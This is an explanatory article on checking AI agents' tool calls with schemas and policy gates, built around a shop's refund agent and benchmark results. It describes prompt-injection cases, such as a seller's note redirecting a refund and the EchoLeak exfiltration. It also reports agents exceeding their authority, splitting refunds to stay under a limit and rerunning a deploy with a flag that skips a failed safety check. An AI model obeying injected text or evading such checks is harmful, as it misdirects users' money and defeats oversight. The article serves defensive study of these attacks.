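# Validating the tool calls of AI agents, and how buyers rank it among agent protections

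## What a tool call is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks a tool, the program runs it, and the model reads the result and continues with its task. A tool is any function the developer has made available, such as one that looks up a record, sends an email or runs a command on a computer. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the function and gives the values, called arguments, to run it with. Tool-call validation means checking that request, including its arguments and the context in which the model made it, before the program runs the function. Companies can also limit an agent's permissions in advance, isolate it from other systems, monitor its actions or have a person approve them. Survey researchers ask buyers which of these protections they want most.

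As an example, an online shop's customer-service agent has three tools. `read_order` returns an order's record, `refund(order_id, amount, account)` pays money into a bank account, and `send_email` writes to the customer. Under company policy, the agent may refund up to 200 euros at a time, and a member of staff must decide on anything larger. Suppliers use similar examples in their documentation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, lists issuing refunds among the things a tool might do, and the sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* covers a refund tool with a 500-dollar limit.

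### One turn of the loop

A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the 49 euros back. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, sends this message to the model with descriptions of the three tools. Each description has a name, a plain-language explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. The harness does not send the tools' code. According to OpenAI, the descriptions go into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation), so the model receives them as text, like the rest of its input.

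The model responds with a call to `read_order`. The harness looks up the order and adds the result to the conversation, labelled with the call's identifier so that the model can match the two. It then sends the whole conversation back. With the order record now in front of it, the model writes its next call:

```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "4417",
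    "amount": 49.00,
    "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
  }
}
```

No money has moved at this point. The call is just a few lines of data in the harness's memory until the harness acts on it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the harness does act, it passes the arguments to the payment system and reports the outcome to the model. The model then writes a `send_email` call and, after one more round, an ordinary answer with no call in it, which ends the loop. Handling the complaint about the kettle has taken three tool calls and four requests to the model.

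A response can also contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. A check that inspects only the first call leaves the others unchecked.

### Where a check can sit

Because the model only proposes a tool call, a developer can put a component between the proposal and the execution. Every call must go through this component, called a policy gate, which allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind. The prototype intercepts the model's response, extracts the text from the call's arguments, compares it with known attack patterns and written policies, and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". If the result is "pending", the agent stays suspended until a reviewer decides.

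Yuan and colleagues argue that most current agent software has no such general checkpoint and forwards the model's calls with little or no inspection. They were presenting a product to fill that gap, which is a reason for some caution about the claim. Some products already have their own controls. *AI Agent Security in 2026*, a practitioner's blog post from April, describes code-enforced permission rules in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

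Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to external tools and data. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release post for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under MCP, a server provides the tools. A client, which is part of the harness, gets the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. A company can therefore check a call in the client, in a gateway on the network between client and server, in the server, or in the system behind the server (here, the shop's payment system).

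The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that servers "must" validate all inputs and control access. It states only that clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and display the arguments before sending them. It leaves the shop to decide what counts as a valid refund.

Each of these locations has different information available. The July 2026 version of the protocol puts the tool's name in a header, a label on the outside of the network request, so that a gateway can authorise calls without opening them. A gateway that reads only this label can block all calls to `refund`, but it cannot distinguish a refund of 49 euros from one of 4,900. A server may also mark some arguments for the client to copy into headers. The rules exclude decimal numbers, so the amount would have to be sent as a whole number of cents, and they advise against copying personal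 data, which presumably includes bank account numbers. The payment system has a record of every refund already paid on order 4417, but not of what the customer complained about. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. That works well for the 200-euro limit, but less well for checking whether this customer asked for this refund, because the evidence for that is in the conversation.

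When a gate denies a call, the harness can return the refusal to the model as the call's result. MCP has a category of error for this purpose, with text that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again. If the shop's agent asks for 490 euros, the gate can return an error stating that the amount exceeds the order total, and the agent may well correct it to 49 in its next call. But the message can also prompt the model to look for a way around the limit.

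Some tool calls never reach the customer's own checks. Model providers run certain tools, such as web search and code execution, on their own machines, and Anthropic notes that these calls have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives a record of them. A company that wants to check such calls in advance must rely on the provider or replace the tool with one it runs itself. Requests can also bypass the harness. Yuan and colleagues state that their prototype does not cover calls issued outside the software it instruments. *AI Agent Security in 2026* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, made public in 2026. A critical function lacked authentication, so an attacker could obtain information directly from the server, with no model involved. This is one reason to check calls at the server even where the client already checks them.

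### Three ways a call goes wrong

The simplest failure is a mistake by the model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of automating approvals in its coding agent, describes an incident from an internal log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. The shop's agent could make a similar mistake by refunding the wrong order when a customer with two open orders mentions "the kettle". A model can also misread a rule, for instance by taking the 200-euro limit to apply to each item in an order. Developers can prevent some of these errors without a check. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in what the program already has. Its example is a refund function with no order number among its arguments, because the code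 supplies it. The shop could do the same with `account` by taking it from the original payment.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel; retrieved documents and tool results, in OpenAI's words, "may shape behavior as directly as user instructions". Yuan and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback, one piece of which contains hidden instructions. The model then emits a database command that reads the whole user table and deletes the audit log. For the shop, suppose that order records include a note field that outside sellers fill in, and one seller writes that refunds for this order go to a different account. The agent calls `read_order` for a legitimate reason, reads the note, and sends the customer's 180-euro refund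 to the seller's account, even though the order is the right one and the amount is under the limit.

In the remaining case, nobody is attacking and the model has understood the request, but it pursues the task beyond its authority. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may both be permitted, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. In one of Anthropic's blunter examples, a deploy command failed a safety check and the agent ran it again with a flag to skip the check. At the shop, a customer is owed 350 euros for a coffee machine. The agent has the refund limit in its instructions and issues two refunds, of 200 and 150 euros, each of which complies with the rule as written.

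Anthropic lists another cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own. From outside, such a call may look like any of the others, and Anthropic's answer in every case is to block the action. Longer lists, such as the ten agent risks from OWASP (a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks), also include dangers like compromised software packages, where a routine, authorised installation brings in the attacker's code.

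Text filters are a poor defence against all three failures. They inspect a model's inputs and outputs for abusive language, personal data, forbidden topics and phrases typical of an attack. A wrong order number looks just like the right one. Two refunds that add up to 350 euros contain no suspicious words, and neither does the email telling the customer that the money is on its way. A filter has its best chance with prompt injection, since it may recognise a crude "ignore previous instructions", but it is much less likely to catch a note about where to send refunds, which reads like ordinary business. Scanning the arguments does catch some attacks, including the database command above, because the harmful content is visible in the text. Whether a refund call is harmful depends on how its values relate to the order, the customer and the company's rules, and a text filter doesn't have that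 information.

In EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a crafted email passed Microsoft's injection filter because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient. Copilot later retrieved the email as background for an answer and, as *AI Agent Security in 2026* recounts, put confidential data in an image link. A Microsoft service then fetched the link automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The blog post reasonably treats this as an argument for securing actions as well as text. But the data left through a link in the answer, so a gate that inspected only tool calls would probably have missed it too.

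### Five protections side by side

| Protection | When it acts | Information it works from | What it can stop | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call validation | After the model writes a call, before the call executes | Tool name, arguments, and whatever context the developer supplies | A particular call that breaks a rule or does not fit the task | Refuses a refund of 350 euros |
| Permission scoping | Before the work starts, when someone grants access | The agent's role or task | Any use of a tool, data set or credential that the agent lacks | The agent has no tool for changing prices |
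| Isolation | Throughout execution | Files, processes and network destinations | Access to anything outside the permitted environment | Code run by the agent cannot contact an unknown server |
| Action monitoring | During or after execution | Calls and results across a whole run, or many runs | Further damage, once someone or something reacts | Flags the second refund on one order |
| Human approval | Before execution, for the calls selected | What the screen displays, plus the reviewer's own knowledge | Any call that the reviewer recognises as wrong | A clerk notices that the account is not the customer's |

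Permission scoping applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent has only the access its task requires. A tool the agent does not have needs no checking. But the shop's agent must be able to pay refunds, and once it has that tool, scoping alone does not separate a good refund from a bad one. Isolation has the same limitation, because the agent is supposed to reach the payment system. This is the main argument for validation, which can refuse one use of a tool and allow the next.

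Validation also has a weakness, because it usually checks calls one at a time. The split refund passes unless the gate keeps a running total for each order, and the money may be gone by the time a separate monitoring system detects the problem. Human approval happens at the same point as validation, and a gate can pass a doubtful call to a person. How much that adds depends on how closely the person reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces such prompts, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the figure may not apply to a clerk who is responsible for the shop's money.

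Approval also covers only the step it is attached to. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who must approve each outgoing message can stop it, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

Suppliers use the word "guardrail" for several of these protections and also for text filters. *AI Agent Security in 2026* describes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as content filters. Anthropic places its automatic check on actions between manual review and "no guardrails", so its use of the word includes control over what an agent does. AWS sells the two under separate names. Bedrock Guardrails screens text, while Policy in AgentCore, as AWS describes it, intercepts an agent's requests at a gateway and evaluates each one before allowing access to the tool.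 A shop that has bought "guardrails" could have either, and only the control on actions would check the model's refund call before it reached the payment system.

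## Checking that a call is well formed

The simplest form of validation compares a call with the tool's schema. This takes no knowledge of the customer, the order or the company's policies, so the same code can do it for every tool. A schema for the shop's refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pay money back to a customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
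    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^(A-)?[0-9]{4}$" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 200 },
      "account":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^DE[0-9]{20}$" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "account"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A pattern specifies which characters a piece of text may contain. Here an order number has four digits, with the prefix "A-" if an outside seller supplied the goods, and an account number is "DE" followed by twenty digits. The last two entries make all three arguments required and forbid any others.

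Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, describe a validator that works through a schema of this kind. It looks up the tool's name, so a call to `issue_refund` would fail at once because the shop has no such tool. It then confirms that every required argument is present, rejects arguments that the schema does not list, and compares each value with its declared type. Where the schema sets a range, a pattern or a fixed list of permitted values (an enum), the validator enforces that too. Four calls to `refund` give these results:

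| Arguments | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id: "4417"`, `amount: 49.00`, `account: "DE89370400440532013000"` | Accepted | Every check passes |
| `order_id: "4417"`, `amount: "49 euros"`, `account: "DE89370400440532013000"` | Rejected | The amount is text, not a number |
| `order_id: "4417"`, `amount: 49.00`, `iban: "DE89370400440532013000"` | Rejected | `account` is missing and `iban` is unknown |
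| `order_id: "4417"`, `amount: 490.00`, `account: "DE89370400440532013000"` | Rejected | The amount is above the maximum |

Some tools have options that the agent was never supposed to use, which is a reason to reject unknown arguments rather than ignore them. Gupta (2026), in *AgentTrustCI*, gives the example of a ticket search that receives the argument `includePrivateNotes`. A validator that rejects any argument outside the schema stops that call even if nobody foresaw it. Gupta's own checker allows extra arguments unless someone has listed them as forbidden.

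The schema can include the maximum of 200 euros because it is a constant. A rule such as "no more than the customer paid for this order" belongs with authorisation instead, because the validator would have to read the order to check it.

### Preventing malformed calls or sending them back

When the validator rejects a call, the harness can return the error to the model and wait for another attempt. Model providers also offer constrained decoding, which prevents most malformed calls and which they market as "strict" tool use. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Under constrained decoding, the provider's software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and limits the next token to those the grammar allows. For example, if the schema requires a number for `amount`,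 the model cannot write "49 euros" there.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers as a whole number. With the strict setting on, the model writes the number 2, where it might otherwise write "two", or "2" in quotation marks. OpenAI launched its version in August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode ensured only that the output was valid JSON, the text format in which models write calls. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) acknowledges that this did not guarantee that the output would match a particular schema. JSON mode would therefore have allowed the call with `iban` in the table, which is valid JSON.

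Anthropic's claim that strict mode leaves "no need to validate and retry tool calls" is fair for types and missing arguments, but too broad for the refund schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a request returns an error if its schema includes minimum or maximum values or limits on text length, because the feature does not support them. The shop would have to remove the 200-euro limit from the schema it sends and check the amount in its own code. Anthropic's flight-search example avoids this problem by listing each permitted number of passengers from 1 to 10, but a list of every amount up to 200 euros would have 20,000 entries. Other providers do support such limits, according to a comparison by dottxt, a supplier that includes its own product. It lists minimum and maximum values as supported by OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

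Strict mode can also fail for reasons unrelated to ranges. If a response reaches its length limit, the call may be cut off partway. A safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, so a refusal may not match it. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so code that requires an exact match may reject a correct choice.

Developers must also make sure that strict mode is on. If they leave the setting out, one of OpenAI's interfaces tries to convert the schema to a strict one. If it cannot, it falls back to best effort, and the only sign is a line in the response that reads `strict: false`. Another OpenAI interface leaves strict mode off by default. OpenAI requires every argument in a strict schema to be compulsory, so an optional one must accept an explicit "null", meaning no value. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request, and the first use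 of a new schema takes longer while its software builds the grammar. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic suggests using strict mode only for the tools where an error would cause real problems.

The grammar can also lead the model to invent a value. Suppose the customer has not given an account number and the model calls `refund` anyway. The grammar requires "DE" and twenty digits, so the model may make up the digits. Without the constraint, it might have written "unknown", which a validator would reject. The shop can reduce this risk by letting `account` be null and having its code ask the customer for the number when it is null.

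Rejecting a call and asking for another attempt works with any model and with any rule that code can check, ranges included, but it takes at least one more request. Zhang and colleagues tested retries with Gecko, which simulates an agent's tools so that the model can rehearse a task, and try again if the rehearsal fails, before it uses the real ones. On simple tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calling, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.25% with no retries to 96.5% with up to three, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds, and the average cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents. Between attempts the model also received a judgement on the whole task, so validation errors alone would probably bring a smaller gain.

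A company can use strict mode to enforce the form of the call and its own code to check that values are in range. The server that runs the tool still needs a validator, because constrained decoding has no effect on requests that bypass the model.

### How much the checks catch

Zhang and colleagues tested their validator on BFCL-Live-Simple, a set of tasks drawn from real use in which one call answers each query. The validator first uses rules to check the call against the schema, then uses a helper model to check for semantic errors, where a value has the right type but the wrong meaning. In one example, a share-price tool's description asks for a stock-market symbol such as AAPL. The value "Apple Inc." is text, as the schema requires, but the tool cannot use it.

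With each of three helper models, the validator accepted all the correct calls and caught all the syntactic errors, which are errors that break the schema. It caught 71% of the semantic errors with GPT-4o as the helper, 69% with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The perfect score on syntactic errors confirms that the code works, but it was expected because the rules check the same schema that defines those errors.

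The semantic result depends partly on the helper's instructions. The helper is told to compare each value with the argument's description and to treat the argument as valid whenever the helper is uncertain. This helps to avoid false blocks (refusals of legitimate calls) but lets more errors through. The paper lists the user's task among the helper's inputs, but the printed instructions don't include checking whether the call is what the user wanted. A refund for the wrong order could therefore pass this check too.

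Zhang and colleagues also removed the whole validator, both its rules and its helper, and ran GPT-4o on BFCL tasks that take several rounds of conversation. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.5%. The scores on this set are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 tasks, so the difference may be only three tasks. When the researchers removed the judge that decides whether a task is complete, accuracy fell to 61.5%, almost the same as GPT-4o's score without Gecko. GPT-4o probably writes few malformed calls, and Gecko's later steps can catch some of the errors that the validator would have found.

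A small model with many tools to choose from benefited much more. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a model from 2024, a choice of 20 tools, most of them irrelevant. Their method splits the tools into groups and asks the model for a call from each group. A rule-based check discards any call that names an unknown tool, has wrong or missing arguments, or has arguments of the wrong type. The model then makes its final choice from the tools whose calls passed the check.

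This method reached 64.8% accuracy. Without the check it reached 52.2%, slightly worse than the 53.5% the model achieved when it saw all 20 tools at once. Without the final choice, accuracy fell to 5.3%, but this is weak evidence about retries in general, because the method then has no step that turns the surviving calls into one answer. The check's 12.5-point gain does not directly apply to a policy gate, because the check here narrows down the tools and does not block a call that is about to run. The two studies suggest that a company with three tools and a strong model has less to gain from schema checks than one running a small model with dozens of tools.

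### Running the checks before release

A team can also use these checks to test a new version of an agent before customers use it. Gupta's AgentTrustCI, a prototype for Java programs, examines traces, which are recordings of an agent's calls, their results and its final answer. For each test request, the team specifies which tools the agent may use, which arguments a call must or must not contain, and which values those arguments may take. AgentTrustCI checks the recorded calls in order and stops at the first violation. It treats empty text as a missing argument, whereas an ordinary schema accepts empty text unless it sets a minimum length or a pattern.

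AgentTrustCI combines these checks with two others that need the whole trace. One checks whether the identifiers, quotations and numbers in the agent's answer appear in the tool results. The other checks the order of the calls and can forbid the agent from using a tool twice. At the shop, a ban on repeating `refund` would catch the split refund for the coffee machine. But the program only counts tool names, so it would also reject two legitimate refunds on different orders.

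Gupta wrote 55 test cases, 30 with a fault and 25 without. The three kinds of check together caught all 30 faults and rejected none of the valid traces. The checks on tools and arguments alone caught 10. These results don't show how well the program would work in practice, because Gupta designed each fault so that only one kind of check could detect it, and used no live agent or real customer data. The speed measurements are more useful. Checking one of these small traces took about 3.4 millionths of a second on average, so computing time is no reason to leave such checks out.

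Replaying old recordings tests the checker but not the agent. Gupta points out that a team must record new traces after it changes an agent, and should review any change to the expected behaviour. If the software adopted the latest trace as the standard without that review, it would approve any error the new version introduced. Even a careful team can test only the requests it thought of, so the shop still needs to check live calls.

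### A well-formed call to the wrong account

The 180-euro refund that a seller's note redirects would pass all these checks. For order A-1043, the agent writes `refund("A-1043", 180, "DE02120300000000202051")`, where the last value is the seller's account. The tool exists, and the call has all three arguments and no others. The order number and the account match their patterns, and the amount is under 200 euros. The validator correctly accepts the call, because the schema doesn't distinguish the seller's account from the customer's.

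Strict mode would not help, since it only ensures that the model writes the seller's account number in the right format. A helper model like Gecko's would not help either, since it would find a plausible account number where the description asks for one. Tests before release would catch the call only if the team had included a similar note and recorded the correct account for it. Schema checks make the agent more reliable by stopping calls that give the amount in words or leave out the account. They do little to stop an attacker, who has no reason to want a malformed call.

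The schema can still improve security by leaving the model fewer choices. If the shop's code fills in the account, the schema no longer needs an `account` argument, and the seller's note cannot redirect the money. A validator that rejects unknown arguments also stops the model from adding the account back. For an email tool, the shop could replace a free-text address with a short list of permitted recipients.

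This only works for values that the code can supply or the developer can list in advance. The model still has to choose the amount, and usually the order. A different note could lead it to refund 180 euros on an order that nobody has complained about, and that call would also be well formed. The gate can refuse it only if it has a rule about when a refund is due, or a record of where the order number and the amount came from.

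## Checking a call against written rules

Rules about when a refund is due belong in the policy gate. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, define what such a gate computes. Agentao is open-source software for running agents under the control of a host application, and its gate is a function:

```
D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}
```

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ (sigma) the current state and P the policy. The state is whatever the software has recorded so far, such as earlier refunds. PROMPT means that a person decides.

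A rule in Agentao has an outcome and three conditions, which test the tool's name, its arguments and the state. The rule applies only if all three conditions hold. The shop's refund limit would be a rule with the outcome PROMPT that applies when the tool is `refund` and `amount` is above 200, in any state.

### Priorities, defaults and failures

Several rules can match the same call, so the gate needs an order of priority. Agentao begins with built-in safety checks. If the user has chosen read-only mode, it then refuses every tool that can change something. Next it applies the prohibitions for the current run, then the host application's rules, then the rules of the chosen mode. The gate stops at the first match. Jin and colleagues put the run's prohibitions before the general rules so that a broad permission cannot override them.

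No such protection stops one of the host's own rules from overriding another. Suppose the shop lists "allow refunds up to 200 euros" above "ask a person if the account number is new". A 180-euro refund to a new account matches the first rule, so the gate allows it without checking the second.

A gate also needs a default for calls that match no rule. Agentao requires a person's confirmation if the developer has marked the tool as needing it, and otherwise allows the call. A stricter option, default deny, blocks any call that no rule permits. If the shop adds a voucher tool and forgets to write a rule for it, default deny blocks the first voucher and a customer complains. Agentao would let the vouchers go out unless the tool was marked for confirmation, and the shop may not notice the missing rule.

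Finally, a gate can crash, time out or receive a call that it cannot fully inspect. A gate fails closed if the harness then treats the call as refused, and fails open if the call runs anyway. AEGIS, the prototype by Yuan and colleagues, reads at most 10,000 pieces of text from a call, down to 32 levels of nesting, and flags the whole call as suspicious if there is more. In one test, an attack hidden 50 levels down triggered this rule. Failing closed makes sense for refunds, because a customer can usually wait an hour for the money, but it lets anyone who can crash the gate stop all refunds.

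### Three refunds of 160 euros

A customer returns an espresso machine that cost 480 euros, and the agent issues three refunds of 160 euros. The shop could write its 200-euro limit as a cap on each refund or as a cap on the running total for the order:

| Call | Cap of 200 on each refund | Cap of 200 on the order's total |
|---|---|---|
| `refund`, 160 euros | Allow | 0 + 160 = 160: allow |
| `refund`, 160 euros | Allow | 160 + 160 = 320: ask a person |
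| `refund`, 160 euros | Allow | 160 + 160 = 320: ask a person |
| Paid without approval | 480 euros | 160 euros |

The cap on each refund is a stateless rule, because its result depends only on the call. Repeating the same call doesn't change the result, so the rule cannot limit a sum. The cap on the total is stateful because its result also depends on Σ, which here is the amount already refunded.

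The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* reports a similar hypothetical from Madhuri Chandoor, in which an agent issues ten refunds of 50 dollars instead of one of 500 that would need review. Chandoor's company, PromptHalo, sells a remedy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) observed the same weakness in a simulated bank. Their gate checked whether the user already knew the recipient but did not limit the total. The user had only asked a question, but after reading an injected instruction, the agent sent four payments of 10,000 dollars to someone in the user's transaction history.

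Stateful rules take more work to get right. The shop must decide what to add up, since a total for each order does not stop a customer who spreads claims over several orders. The gate must also count a refund when it allows the call, and subtract it if the payment fails. Otherwise, if the model puts three refund calls in one response and the gate checks them all before any money moves, the total is still zero at each check and all three pass.

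The record must also come from a source the agent cannot write to. The NOMOS gate takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. If the model outputs a claim that an earlier refund was reversed, the total does not change.

NOMOS also treats a user's approval as state, and each approval covers only one change. In an airline test, a customer approved a booking, the booking failed on a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate refused the retry, and the agent passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the refusal by arguing that a retry can differ from what the user approved, but the customer would probably consider it a false block.

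### Where the rules come from

Many companies already have a written policy for their staff, but it may be too vague for a program to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules and 24% gave only general goals. One included an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe" but did not define "unsafe".

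The researchers then examined three policies in detail, for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. They found that symbolic guardrails, which are fixed checks in ordinary code that involve no model, could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. A typical check confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it. An earlier version of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, counts 42 of 51 requirements as enforceable this way for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical policy is weaker evidence than the other two because the researchers had a language model write it.

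Even a precise-looking sentence can be ambiguous. The shop's policy of "up to 200 euros at a time" fits both caps in the table, so whoever writes the rule decides whether the espresso machine costs the shop 160 or 480 euros before a person reviews the case.

Yu and colleagues at the company Corners built NOMOS to turn a policy document into rules for a gate. The software first splits the document into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a list that a person has prepared. One condition is `cabin_is_basic_economy`, used for the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" in an airline's policy. A checker that uses no model compares each proposed rule with the tools' schemas, and repairs or rejects those that could not work. Because the model's proposals vary, NOMOS runs this step five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs.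 It stores each remaining rule with the sentence it came from, so the gate can send that sentence to the agent when it refuses a call.

For the airline, 79 proposals became 10 rules. For an online retailer, 53 became 5. Many of the proposals that disappeared were duplicates, but the checker also found structural faults in 29 of the airline proposals and 7 of the retail ones:

| Fault | Airline | Retail | Effect in a live gate |
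|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Customers must log in before they can log in |
| The rule demands approval for tools that only read | 5 | 0 | The agent needs permission to look up a flight |
| The condition uses an argument the tool does not have | 8 | 1 | The gate refuses every such call |
| Nothing in the system can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | The gate refuses every such call |
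| The rule covers all tools, whatever the sentence was about | 11 | 2 | The gate restricts unrelated work |

To measure the checker's effect, Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks for another set of proposals. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so a company can't rely on a better model to prevent them.

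A rule can also pass these checks and be wrong. A telecom company's instruction was to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying the rule against recordings of an agent with no gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. Any company with logs of its agent's work can run the same test before it switches a rule on.

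### Rules that never fire

Most of the faults in the table make a gate refuse too many calls, which somebody soon notices. Wrongly allowing a call is harder to notice, and NOMOS can do this when a fact is missing. A precondition still blocks the call, because it blocks until its condition is true, but a prohibition lets the call through, because it blocks only while its condition is true.

Suppose the shop forbids refunds where `recipient` is not the customer's account, but its refund tool names that argument `account`. No refund call has a `recipient`, so the condition is never true and the gate allows every refund. The rule is loaded and the log shows no refusals, just as it would if nobody had attempted a forbidden refund.

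Yu and colleagues encountered this fault on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while injected text in emails, files and messages tries to redirect them. In the part that simulates the chat service Slack, a rule against unknown recipients checked an argument that several tools did not have. Attacks succeeded through those tools in 15 of 105 trials. The researchers then added a check that compares each condition with the tool's arguments and substitutes a broader condition when the two don't match, and no attack succeeded after that.

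The repair also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The earlier figure was higher partly because the rule did nothing before the repair. Slack tasks often involve posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent has found in a message, and the working rule refused any target that the user had not named.

### Letting a model supply the facts

Some rules depend on facts that ordinary code cannot easily extract from text. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to supply these facts, then applies fixed rules to make the decision. The 180-euro refund on order A-1043, which a seller's note redirects, shows how this would work at the shop.

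ActGov first works out from the user's request which tools and resources the task needs, and it refuses any call outside that boundary (default deny). `refund` is within the boundary, so the software fills in a record about the call. Code computes some entries, such as whether the action is high-risk. For others, a model reads the context and picks from a fixed list of values, such as whether the account number came from the user or from outside material. ActGov never asks the model whether the refund is safe. The software then combines entries with AND, OR and NOT. Here the record would show a high-risk action and an account number from outside material, so a rule against sending money based on such material would block the refund.

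A language model also drafts the rules, from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and observed attacks. Before anyone uses them, a program called Z3 searches for a combination of record entries for which the rules would violate a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the drafting model revises the rules. Otherwise, the rules meet the requirement for every possible record.

That proof covers the records but not the text behind them. If the seller's note misleads the model into recording the account as the customer's own, the rules will correctly allow a refund based on a false record. The attack is still harder than before, because the attacker has to use the note to change one particular entry and can't simply argue for the payment.

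### Results on benchmarks

Yu and colleagues and the ActGov researchers each tested their own system on AgentDojo. Both also tested Progent, an earlier system from 2025 that also checks every call against rules about tool names and arguments. In Progent's automatic version, a model writes new rules for each user request. The ActGov rows below show results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the four agent models in that study. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties.

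| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded, without → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Progent, run by Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
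| ActGov | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| Progent, run by the ActGov researchers | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| Progent, run by the ActGov researchers | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |

All three systems stop nearly all the attacks, and they differ mainly in how much ordinary work they prevent. The loss of completed tasks is only a rough measure of false blocks, because agents also fail for other reasons. In the banking test, some of NOMOS's loss came from runs where the gate blocked nothing.

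Some of these numbers make the systems look better than they are. AgentDojo comes without a written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each part, and they revised the banking policy after looking at ordinary runs. ActGov's rules were developed from half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested on the other half, with human review along the way. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. The rules did not cover the new work, so the gate, which denies calls by default, refused it.

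Progent's published results are better than those from the re-runs. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers reported that 0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with hand-written rules and 1.0% with rules written by a model. Most of the attacks that succeeded in the banking re-run exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". Such a request names no account, so rules derived from it cannot restrict which account is paid. NOMOS's rule came from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. The rule stopped those attacks but also blocked a legitimate payment whose account number appeared only in the bill.

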